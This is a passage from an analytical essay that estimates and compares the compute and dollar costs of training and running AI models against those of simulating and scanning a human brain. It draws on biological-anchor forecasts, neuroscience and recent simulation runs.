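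These gains came from reinforcement learning as well as from reasoning at inference. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training, so it added to the developers' training costs. It taught the models to use long reasoning well, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Radar Digital also notes that the scores came from tests with different setups.

The cost of running a model for an hour depends heavily on how much it reads and writes. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so an hour of output at 10 tokens a second would cost a customer 90 cents. In one of its experiments with automated researchers, Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each of them. At the list price, that would buy 880,000 output tokens an hour, or more than 240 a second. Customers also pay for input tokens, and these probably accounted for much of the $22, because an agent that works for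 hours has to reread its files, its earlier steps and the results of its experiments.

List prices include a profit. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent less than $3 billion on computing for customers, or at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. If the same proportion applied to Opus 4.6, generating 10 tokens a second for an hour would cost Anthropic up to 16 cents, and an hour of automated research would cost up to $4.

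Counting operations gives a lower figure. An H100 working at 40% of its maximum could run 200 copies of the example model at 10 tokens a second, for about one cent an hour each. If the model had Nesov's 450 billion active parameters, the chip could run 44 copies, for between four and five cents an hour each. Sixteen cents is not far above this. Some gap is expected because a chip generating text has to fetch the weights from memory for every token, so it often spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them, and because companies keep spare capacity for busy hours.

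For the trained system, m could therefore be anywhere from about one cent to several dollars per copy-hour, depending mostly on how many tokens an hour of work takes.

Long reasoning has raised the cost of both training and inference. At Anthropic, inference doesn't seem to be taking a growing share of computing spending, as it should by now if reasoning had simply shifted the industry's costs from training to inference. Its share was about 40% in 2025 on Epoch AI's figures and less than a third in the first half of 2026 on Downing's, though the two may define inference differently. Demand for inference is certainly rising. In a May 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But research computing has also grown quickly, and a good deal of it now consists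 of models generating long attempts during reinforcement learning.

### How many copies could the training hardware run?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, used Cotra's report to estimate how many AI workers might suddenly appear once someone trained a system that could do any job a person can do remotely. Whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the number of people who worked at Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

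Readers objected that a developer might have spent its whole budget on training and have none left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that a company that could raise money for a speculative project could probably raise the same amount again once the project had worked. This seems right for a developer that rents its chips, and one that owns them still has them to run the copies after training ends.

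The number of copies is large because the assumed training compute is very large. Cotra's models perform 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so running one copy at human speed takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year. Running several hundred million copies for a year would take about 10^32 FLOP, which is between Cotra's median training estimates for the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. If a human-level model took only 10^26 FLOP to train and still needed 10^16 FLOP/s to run, its training compute would run about 320 copies for a year.

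Current models need much less than that to run, so the number doesn't fall nearly so far.

| Training computation | Computation to run one copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^32 FLOP, implied by Karnofsky's number | 10^16 FLOP/s | 320 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP/s | 320 |
| 10^26 FLOP, the example model | 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 1.6 million |
| 7 × 10^25 FLOP, Nesov's guess for Claude Opus 4 models | 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 250,000 |
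| The same model at 240 tokens a second | 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 10,000 |

The bottom row probably comes closest to how companies use models for long, difficult tasks. Ten thousand extra researchers would still be a lot for one company, but tens of thousands of times fewer than Karnofsky had in mind. Today's models can't do everything a remote worker can, so none of the rows based on them is a count of human-level workers.

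Karnofsky's argument looks stronger if one counts all of a developer's hardware, since final training runs now occupy only part of it. At $2 per H100-hour, the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 would have rented about 2.2 million chips for the whole quarter. In principle, those chips could have run about 450 million copies of the example model at 10 tokens a second. The same money would have paid for 28 million copies of a model like Opus 4.6 at 16 cents an hour each, or about 1.1 million automated researchers working around the clock at $4 an hour each.

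## Does machine learning have to repeat evolution or a lifetime of learning?

Copying a brain saves the most if training a network means repeating evolution as well as a lifetime of learning. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argued that it does.

### What animals know at birth

Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Zador argued that even a very clever learning algorithm would struggle to teach such skills in so little time, so most of them must be innate. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

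Humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, but Zador thinks that they too start with inherited brain circuits that support learning. When a rat pup first explores outside the nest, some of its neurons already tend to fire in particular places. The pup has to learn the layout of its surroundings, but not how to map them. Zador suggested that inherited circuits may help children learn faces and language in a similar way.

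An artificial network usually starts with random weights, so its training has to supply both what a brain inherits through evolution and what an animal learns in its lifetime. Zador therefore proposed that supervised learning (training on labelled examples) could just as well be called "supervised evolution". This would help explain why networks need so many examples. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million examples. To get as many, a child would have to ask a question every second for about four months without sleeping.

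The genome limits how much a newborn can inherit, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. A human brain has about 10^14 connections, and naming the target of each one takes about 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10^15 bits in all. The genome has 3 × 10^9 letters of two bits each, about 600,000 times less than that. It must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a list of connections.

Everything a newborn inherits from evolution fits into less than a gigabyte. This limits how much a developer would have to find, but not how long the search would take. A ten-digit passcode, for example, is short, but guessing it at random may take billions of tries.

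### Packing a network into a genome

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a small artificial genome could hold working skills, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). Their genome was a small network that generated a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the whole large network.

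To find a good genome, they trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, used the small network to generate a new large one, and repeated the cycle. Then they tested large networks generated from the genome, with no training.

| Task | Connections and other parameters | Compression | Score without training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
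|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10% on either task. The method also worked for two video games and for a simulated cheetah that had to run. Ordinary training often taught the cheetah to tumble along on its head or slide on its back. Cheetahs generated from a genome ran normally. They also adapted to a 50% increase in gravity faster than cheetahs that started with a full copy of the trained weights.

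A small genome can therefore encode a lot of ability. But Zador's argument also depends on inherited structure making later learning faster, and the results on that were mixed. On the photographs, the generated networks started with higher scores but then improved at the same rate as other networks. For learning to recognise clothes, a genome for digits was slightly worse than no genome. A genome for photographs helped with house numbers, cutting the training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the trained weights worked equally well but required transferring 92 times as many numbers.

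The experiment also suggests how much computation it takes to find a genome. For the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 cycles of 10,000 images each, or about 83 passes through the training set, compared with about 20 for ordinary training. Finding the genome therefore took roughly four times as much training of the large network, plus the training of the small one. In Cotra's estimates, by contrast, evolution took 10^17 times as much computation as a lifetime of learning. The digits are an easy problem, though, and the method passes what each network learned straight back into the genome, which engineers can do but animals can't.

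### Learning from people who have already learned

A language model learns from text written mostly by people with evolved and educated brains, so it doesn't start where the first animals did. The text includes results of those people's learning, such as proofs that took years to find and common ways for contracts to go wrong. The model can learn a result without repeating the search that produced it, much as a student does.

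A rough calculation shows how much computation this might save. Suppose a writer produces 1,000 words an hour, or about 1,300 tokens. At Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s, the writer's brain performs nearly 3 × 10^15 FLOP per token. Training a model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's guess for some of the Claude models, takes about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per token, a thousandth as much. Developers may have to pay for the text, but they don't have to recompute the writer's thinking, upbringing or ancestry.

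The calculation overstates the writer's contribution, since much of a brain does other things and much of what people write is repetitive. Still, it weakens the contrast between emulating a brain and training an AI, because both draw on what people have already learned. An emulation inherits everything one brain learned, while a language model inherits what millions of people have written down, which includes a great deal of law and programming but little of how to ride a bicycle.

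Developers also have a better search method than evolution. Natural selection gets very little information from an animal's life, essentially just its number of offspring, which reflects the combined effect of all its genes. Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses a single backward pass to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. Testing those changes one at a time in a model with 450 billion weights would take 450 billion runs. Similarly, a thief could always open a combination lock within ten tries if the lock showed which digits were right after each guess.

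Designers can supply some of the scaffold. Zador's example is the convolutional network, which applies the same feature detectors to every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. The idea came partly from studies of the visual cortex, so its designers could use a wiring rule that evolution had found without repeating the search.

A short period of training can also give a model a useful starting structure for learning. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) first trained models for 500 steps on an artificial language with the nested structure of human ones. This helped the models learn from fewer tokens, about as much as the best earlier artificial languages did. It also gave them a humanlike difficulty learning implausible languages, such as ordinary text in reverse.

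### A lifetime's computation and no more

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes argued that training an AI might eventually need no more computation than a human brain does while growing up. He assumed that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from those used in today's networks, that people can understand it, and that somebody will eventually work it out. When a commenter asked why anyone should believe these assumptions, Byrnes replied that the post only argued for what would follow if they were true.

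Cotra had multiplied the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP by a thousand, partly because existing models needed so much data. Byrnes answered that a brain-like algorithm would presumably need about as much data as a brain. Cotra also cited the general inefficiency of human inventions compared with natural ones, but Byrnes thought this counted the same inefficiency twice. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need to match a brain, and Byrnes estimated that a computer of the time would use about 200 kilowatts to do that, 10,000 times as much power as a brain. That gap already reflects the inefficiency of human machines, so it would make no sense to multiply by another thousand to account for it.

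Byrnes expected the right factor to be well below one, because someone who understood the brain's algorithm could run it without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, an animal may need a ring of 30 neurons to produce a steady rhythm, while a programmer can compute a sine wave with a single line of code.

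Byrnes put the probability that such a training run would cost less than $10 million at above 25%. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of the chip's maximum speed, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million. Avoiding that expense would save an emulation project little money. Finding the algorithm could cost far more, but some of that research would probably be neuroscience that an emulation project also has to pay for.

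Training might still take a long time if the algorithm had to learn from one experience at a time. In the comments, Byrnes imagined making ten copies of a model resembling an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, and a third builds a virtual sandcastle. The post had assumed, as a worst case, that a developer couldn't combine everything the copies learned in one model. A commenter objected that animals can't split and merge, so their brains are no evidence either way, and that game-playing programs had learned in hours by playing thousands of games in parallel. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help but wasn't sure how much, because a student has to learn multiplication before advanced algebra, however many copies of the student there are.

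This dispute is mostly about how long training takes, since 10^24 FLOP costs roughly the same whether one copy or ten perform it. Byrnes thought training was unlikely to take decades, even with a single stream of experience. At the speed of AlphaStar's training, the whole upbringing would take 140 days.

### Do biological figures tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole comparison in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters. He noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy too differently for that comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky argued that they must use computation just as differently, and that we take comparisons of their computation seriously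 only because we know less about how they use it.

On this view, the computation needed to build a mind falls as the builders learn more. Evolution's total, which the essay puts at about 10^43 operations, is "just not a relevant fact". Yudkowsky had always thought it a large overestimate of the computation needed, because rerunning evolution is what someone would do if they had no idea how to design a mind.

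He was also confident that a good designer could build a mind that needs less computation than a brain. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has to split its work into an enormous number of simultaneous steps. A chip can use that method too if necessary, but it can also perform billions of steps one after another, which a brain can't do. Some tasks should therefore need much less computation on a chip.

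Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) collected several replies. Karnofsky would have taken power consumption seriously as a measure if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, if insect-like abilities had appeared at about an insect's power consumption, and if there had been no better measure, but he thought computation was better. Vanessa Kosoy, a commenter on the essay, explained how a biological figure could serve as an upper limit. Engineers will match the brain by the time they have as much computation as it uses, or sooner if its algorithm isn't the best possible. This argument holds only if researchers find good algorithms soon after the hardware for them exists.

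The history of computer chess provides evidence for both sides. Paul Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 world computer championship with later ones. Modern software would have won with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, and modern hardware would have cut the budget by much more than a factor of a thousand. But more hardware could hardly have brought the old software up to the standard of 2015, which suggests that knowledge matters most for reaching levels that nobody has reached before.

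Yudkowsky's objection to the evolution figure seems right, at least when the figure is used as a central estimate of what an engineer would need. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to an emulation, which has to copy the brain's method of computing. Biology is therefore a reasonable guide to e, the hourly cost of running an emulation, while training runs are a better guide to T.

### What happened after 2020

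Yudkowsky suspected that a larger version of GPT-3 would soon stop improving, but it didn't. In a 2026 review, Alexander concludes that progress has mostly been as smooth and measurable as Cotra expected, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. He also credits Yudkowsky with rightly expecting AI to arrive earlier than Cotra forecast.

According to Alexander, Cotra's main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She relied largely on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years. She suspected that progress on harder problems would be slower, so she assumed an improvement of about 30% a year. The actual figure was about 200%, meaning that each year the same result took a third as much computation. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this made effective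 computation grow 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold she had expected.

A threefold gain every year for six years multiplies to about 730. Kaplan disclosed that 10^26 FLOP was enough to train most of the Claude models of 2026. At that rate of gain, matching them with the methods of 2020 would take about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. Before this conversion, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the computation of a human upbringing and a hundredth of 10^28 FLOP, the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor after both of her corrections. After the conversion, the figure is above that median but less than a hundredth of the short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP. The conversion is rough because measured rates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

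By late 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Alexander treats the steady growth in task length as evidence against Cotra's short-horizon anchor, since models progressed beyond tasks lasting seconds without becoming transformative. This seems to confuse two measures. Cotra's horizon is how long a model has to wait for feedback in training, whereas task length is how long the work takes a person. If anything, a model that learned largely by predicting the next token and can now do a day's work is evidence that training doesn't need long waits for feedback.

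So developers have reached this level of ability with about 10^15 times less computation than Cotra's figure for evolution, and perhaps a hundred times as much as one upbringing takes. The abilities that models still lack may take more computation, but there is no sign that they will take anything like 10^41 FLOP.

### What people still learn from less

People need far less data than current models do. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a child encounters between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. Nesov's guess for the Claude models implies about 27 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion words, which is 20,000 to 200,000 times as many.

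The gap in computation is much smaller. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years. Training the model would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 200 times as much. The child's brain does far more computation per word, much of it to process the accompanying sights and sounds. A developer pays mainly for computation, so training on 20 trillion words is less wasteful than it sounds, as long as that much text is available.

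Researchers are trying to close the gap. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter track (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, 2026). The 2026 rules allow at most ten passes through the data (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Baby Scale* (2026), which used recordings of individual children's language environments, attributes the gap to some mixture of the model's architecture, its training method and the kind of data it gets.

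*HRM-Text* (2026) reports a larger saving. Its model has a billion parameters, learned from 40 billion tokens and cost $1,500 to train. It performed about as well as open models with two to seven billion parameters, whose training took 96 to 432 times as much computation. The model was trained only on instructions paired with good responses, so some of the saving may come from work already done by the people or AI models that wrote the responses. Forty billion tokens is still at least 30 times what a 13-year-old has heard and read.

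Needing less data is a bigger advantage on the job, where data is scarce. A new employee learns a firm's habits in a few months from a modest number of examples. A trained model with fixed weights usually depends on written notes instead, and has to process them again for each new task. For a model with 450 billion active parameters, processing 50,000 tokens of notes takes about two minutes of H100 time, which costs about six cents. Storing the processed notes can avoid some of this repetition. Relying on notes adds to the running cost m rather than to T, and it covers only what somebody has written down.

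The skills an emulation inherits from the brain it copies are hardest to replace with training when they have left few records and feedback is slow or expensive. Reinforcement learning can make up for missing records if a computer can check the results, as it can in programming. It is much harder to use for calming an angry client or finding a leak behind a wall. Byrnes thought it very unlikely that a model would need tens of thousands of hours of handling real objects and talking to people. If it did, thirty thousand hours would take one robot almost three and a half years. A hundred robots could do it in less than two weeks, but only if a developer can merge what they learn.

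## What does a brain emulation cost to run?

A software emulator has to run all of the old program, including the parts the job doesn't need. A brain emulation has the same drawback because it copies the brain's way of solving problems along with the solutions. The computer has to store and keep updating every synapse the engineers include, even those the task doesn't use.

A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, nearly 400 times Nesov's guess for the active parameters of some Claude models. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. An emulated lawyer who only reads contracts could perhaps do without much of it, but nobody knows which parts. A developer training a network for legal work doesn't have to work out what to remove, because the network never had to control a body.

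### How much detail?

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 FLOP/s, for simple networks of model neurons, and 10^30 FLOP/s, for models that track the molecules inside the cells.

An H100 performs fewer operations per second when running a brain model than when training an AI. It reaches 10^15 FLOP/s only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. Brain models consist of small, scattered updates, which the chip's ordinary circuits perform at no more than about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At that speed, Sandberg and Bostrom's low figure requires 15 chips and their high figure requires 15 quadrillion.

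Zanichelli and colleagues work out two scenarios near the lower end. The simple one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons and synapses of fixed strength. Incoming signals raise a neuron's voltage, which then leaks away. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, the brief electrical pulse by which neurons communicate. Simulating one such neuron takes only 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond.

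The detailed scenario divides each neuron into five connected compartments and calculates how ions flow through the channels in each. Its synapses weaken briefly after heavy use and then recover. Two to five compartments seem to capture what matters in many situations, but a highly detailed model could need hundreds. Both scenarios leave out glial cells, the chemicals that adjust whole regions of the brain at once, and any lasting change in the synapses.

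In the detailed scenario, the computer updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. Each neuron takes 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s, and each synapse takes 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s, or 8 FLOP per update.

neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 FLOP/s = 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, gives a rounder figure of about 10^19 FLOP/s, with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes).

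At full speed, about 210,000 H100s could do the arithmetic for $420,000 an hour, at $2 per chip-hour, but they couldn't read the synapse data fast enough. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 2.7 × 10^19 bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so an emulation run this way would need about 9 million chips and cost $18 million an hour.

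### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of that work is unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, each of its synapses has something to transmit in one step out of 10,000. In the other 9,999, the computer merely recalculates how far the effects of the last spike have faded. They fade along a known curve:

y(t) = y(0) · e^(−t/τ)

Here y is one of the synapse's changing quantities, t is the time since the last spike, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. The computer can therefore ignore the synapse until the next spike arrives and then calculate its current state in one step, which is called event-driven updating. Each update takes about 100 FLOP, mostly for three exponentials like the one above.

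1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

That is 800 times less than before. Simulating the neurons takes as much computation as before, because their voltages change continuously in such a detailed model and the computer still has to follow them step by step. So the total falls only by a factor of about 44, and neurons now account for 95% of it.

Real machines would save less because they lose time to irregular memory access and to sending spikes between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the advantage also shrinks in dense, highly active networks, where keeping track of events adds substantial work. Allowing a factor of seven for all this raises the synapses' share to about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

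Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* gives a rule of thumb of 1 to 10 million operations per second for each neuron and its synapses. A whole human brain would then need 9 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is consistent with the event-driven figures and far below 10^19 FLOP/s.

### Paying for learning by the hour

An emulation built like this could never form a lasting memory. That may be tolerable for a task that takes a few minutes, but an emulated lawyer working on a case for a month would need plasticity. The computer would have to run the plasticity rules for as long as the emulation worked, so the running cost would include the cost of learning, in addition to what researchers would spend to find the rules.

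How much computation simulating synaptic changes adds depends on the rules that govern them. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. The computer has to update synapses only when there are spikes, so this adds perhaps another 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Other models derive the change in a synapse from the level of calcium inside it, which varies all the time. Tracking calcium 10,000 times a second would take about as much computation as the synapses did before event-driven updating. If the model only needs to follow the fall in calcium, which takes tens of milliseconds, 100 updates a second may be enough, and these would take 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. If it also needs to follow the rise, which takes about a millisecond, it may need 1,000 updates a second. Calcium alone would then take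 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than everything else together. Synapses grow and are removed over days, so modeling this adds hardly any arithmetic.

| Part of the model | FLOP/s, updating everything 10,000 times a second | FLOP/s, event-driven synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Lasting plasticity | left out | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| Total | 1.4 × 10^19 | about 6 × 10^17 |

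On these assumptions, learning takes about a quarter of the computation. At full speed, 9,000 H100s could do the whole computation for $18,000 an hour.

Plasticity also increases the memory needed to run many copies, which FLOP counts don't measure. A thousand copies of a trained model can share a single set of weights because the weights never change, so one H100 can serve dozens of copies at once. A thousand emulations of the same lawyer would start with identical synapses, but each would alter its own within minutes of starting work. Every copy would then need its own memory for everything that has changed or might change.

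### Memory sets the size of the machine

Event-driven updating reduces how often the computer reads a synapse, but the computer still has to keep every synapse in memory. Each synapse needs three four-byte numbers for its current state and a fourth for the address of the receiving neuron, for a total of 16 bytes. Lasting plasticity requires further numbers, such as calcium levels and traces of recent spikes, which bring the total to roughly 32 bytes. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 5.4 petabytes.

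An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so it takes 68,000 of them to hold one emulation. Engineers could probably reduce that number by storing most values at half the usual precision. The addresses have to stay the same size, so this would bring each synapse down to 18 bytes. They could also prune the network by deleting its weakest synapses.

| Stored per synapse | Synapses kept | Memory in petabytes | H100s | Cost per hour |
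|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | All | 5.4 | 68,000 | $136,000 |
| 18 bytes | All | 3.1 | 38,000 | $77,000 |
| 18 bytes | Half | 1.5 | 19,000 | $38,000 |
| 18 bytes | A quarter | 0.8 | 10,000 | $19,000 |

A reasonable range for e, the hourly cost of running an emulation, is therefore $20,000 to $80,000, with 10,000 to 40,000 chips. These figures are rough, and everything below about $80,000 depends on pruning synapses. Pruning is plausible because the strengths of real synapses vary enormously and many are very weak, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly without half its synapses. The cost could also exceed $80,000. If the numbers used for plasticity need full precision, because they add up very small changes over a long time, the hourly cost is about $110,000 even with half precision for the rest.

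The range also depends on how often neurons fire. At an average of one spike per second, the computer has to move about 10^16 bytes a second to and from memory, roughly a tenth of what 38,000 H100s could do under ideal conditions. Reading from scattered memory locations achieves perhaps 10% to 30% of the ideal rate, so 38,000 chips would be just about enough. If the memory performs well, they might even run the emulation at up to three times human speed, which would cut the cost of an hour of its work to as little as a third. At seven spikes per second, the machine would need between 85,000 and 250,000 chips to keep up.

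Running an emulation on a supercomputer would cost a similar amount to renting chips. El Capitan, which Zanichelli and colleagues use as an example, has over 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, almost exactly enough for one emulation at 32 bytes per synapse. Supercomputers typically cost around $600 million. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is nearly $14,000 an hour before electricity, staff and repairs.

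Because memory is the limit, emulations will probably get cheaper more slowly than arithmetic does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak arithmetic speed of hardware has grown by a factor of 3 every two years, memory speed by 1.6, and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory.

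### What people have actually run

The best-known run at human scale is that of Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. They simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. The number of neurons in each region and the likelihood of connections between regions came from scans of one of the researchers' own brains. The individual connections were random. (The average numbers of connections per neuron that they list add up to only half of 47.8 trillion, possibly because each connection has two kinds of receptor.)

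Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds when they fired 15 times, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The widely quoted figure of 120 times slower than real time therefore corresponds to the highest firing rate. Even at the lowest rate, simulating an hour of activity would take about 910,000 chip-hours. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a model with the same numbers of neurons and synapses, identifies the bottleneck as memory size, memory speed and communication between chips rather than computation.

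The run was slow even though the model did much less than an emulation would have to. It had no lasting plasticity, no delays between neurons, and fewer than a third of the brain's synapses. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also didn't keep a record of each synapse. The chips had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which came to less than 5 bytes per synapse across all of them. An emulation can't save memory this way, because much of what the person learned is in the individual synapses.

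Golosio and colleagues' own software does store them. They used it to simulate 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 of Nvidia's older V100 chips. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. In another test, they put 2.5 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte chip. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would fill 67,000 chips, so the memory estimates above are at least the right order of magnitude.

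The speed estimates look optimistic by comparison. Scaling up the macaque model in proportion to its synapses gives 3.4 million chip-hours for an hour of human brain activity, and scaling up Lu and colleagues' fastest run the same way gives 3.2 million. The agreement must be partly luck, since the chips and the models differ. An H100 reads its memory nearly four times as fast as a V100. If it does the work of four older chips, each hour of activity costs about $1.7 million, more than 20 times the $77,000 in the table. That figure assumes simple neurons and no learning. Better software may close much of the gap, but nobody has done it at this scale yet.

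Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more computation. In 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million neurons, each made of many compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The estimated computing speed was 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If both figures describe the same run, each neuron and its synapses needed about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per second of activity. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 160 times the total in Zanichelli and colleagues' detailed scenario before any savings. One of the researchers, Anton Arkhipov, warned in GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate.

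The largest run so far is from September 2026. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The machine sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak, as one would expect of a job that consists mostly of fetching scattered data. Feng and colleagues don't report how fast the simulation ran relative to real time, so its cost per hour of simulated activity can't be calculated.

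They did save memory by recreating synapses instead of storing them. Their synapses are random, and a computer's random numbers come from a formula that always gives the same results from the same starting value, so the program can discard a synapse and recreate it whenever a spike arrives. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works only because the synapses are random and never change, so it can't reproduce the connections a particular person acquired in thirty years of practising law. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity for a different reason, which was that biologists don't yet know enough about it to set its parameters across a whole brain.

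### What if the brain's method isn't needed?

The much lower figure of 10^15 FLOP/s that Cotra used for the brain comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, whatever the method. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several approaches. One modeled the brain's mechanisms just closely enough to reproduce its performance. Another scaled up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina. He also used the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit.

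He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, that anything from 10^13 to 10^17 is plausible, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. These estimates assume the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

The detailed emulation's 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s is 600 times Carlsmith's central estimate. Half of that comes from the equations for the neurons. Four fifths of the neurons are in the cerebellum, where most of the cells are tiny and might not need five compartments each. If every neuron were modeled as leaky integrate-and-fire, the neurons would take at most 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Event-driven synapses would add 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, not counting overheads or lasting plasticity. An emulation might therefore come within Carlsmith's plausible range if such simple neurons were good enough.

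Running a brain emulation would cost much more than Carlsmith's estimate of the computation suggests, because that estimate assumes the computer has all the memory it needs. Fifteen H100s can perform 10^15 FLOP/s on scattered arithmetic, for $30 an hour. But storing 170 trillion synapses at one byte each would take more than 2,000 H100s, at over $4,000 an hour, and one byte is too little to record where a synapse leads. A system that does the same work by another method doesn't have to store the synapses. Engineers might build such a system by training a smaller network to imitate an emulation, but they would then still have to pay for training.

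## What does scanning a brain cost?

An emulation project can skip the computation of a human upbringing, which would cost only about $1.4 million, but it has to measure the results of that upbringing in one person's synapses. With 2026 methods, that measurement would cost well over $100 billion.

The measurement produces a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that join them. Nobody has made one for a human or even a mouse. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and a whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger. The largest complete connectome covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, as Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reported in September 2026.

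### Preparing the tissue

Technicians first pump chemicals through the brain to preserve its structure, then remove the brain from the skull. In animals, this is part of euthanasia. The chemicals cost little compared with the later steps, but those steps all depend on how well the chemicals preserved the brain.

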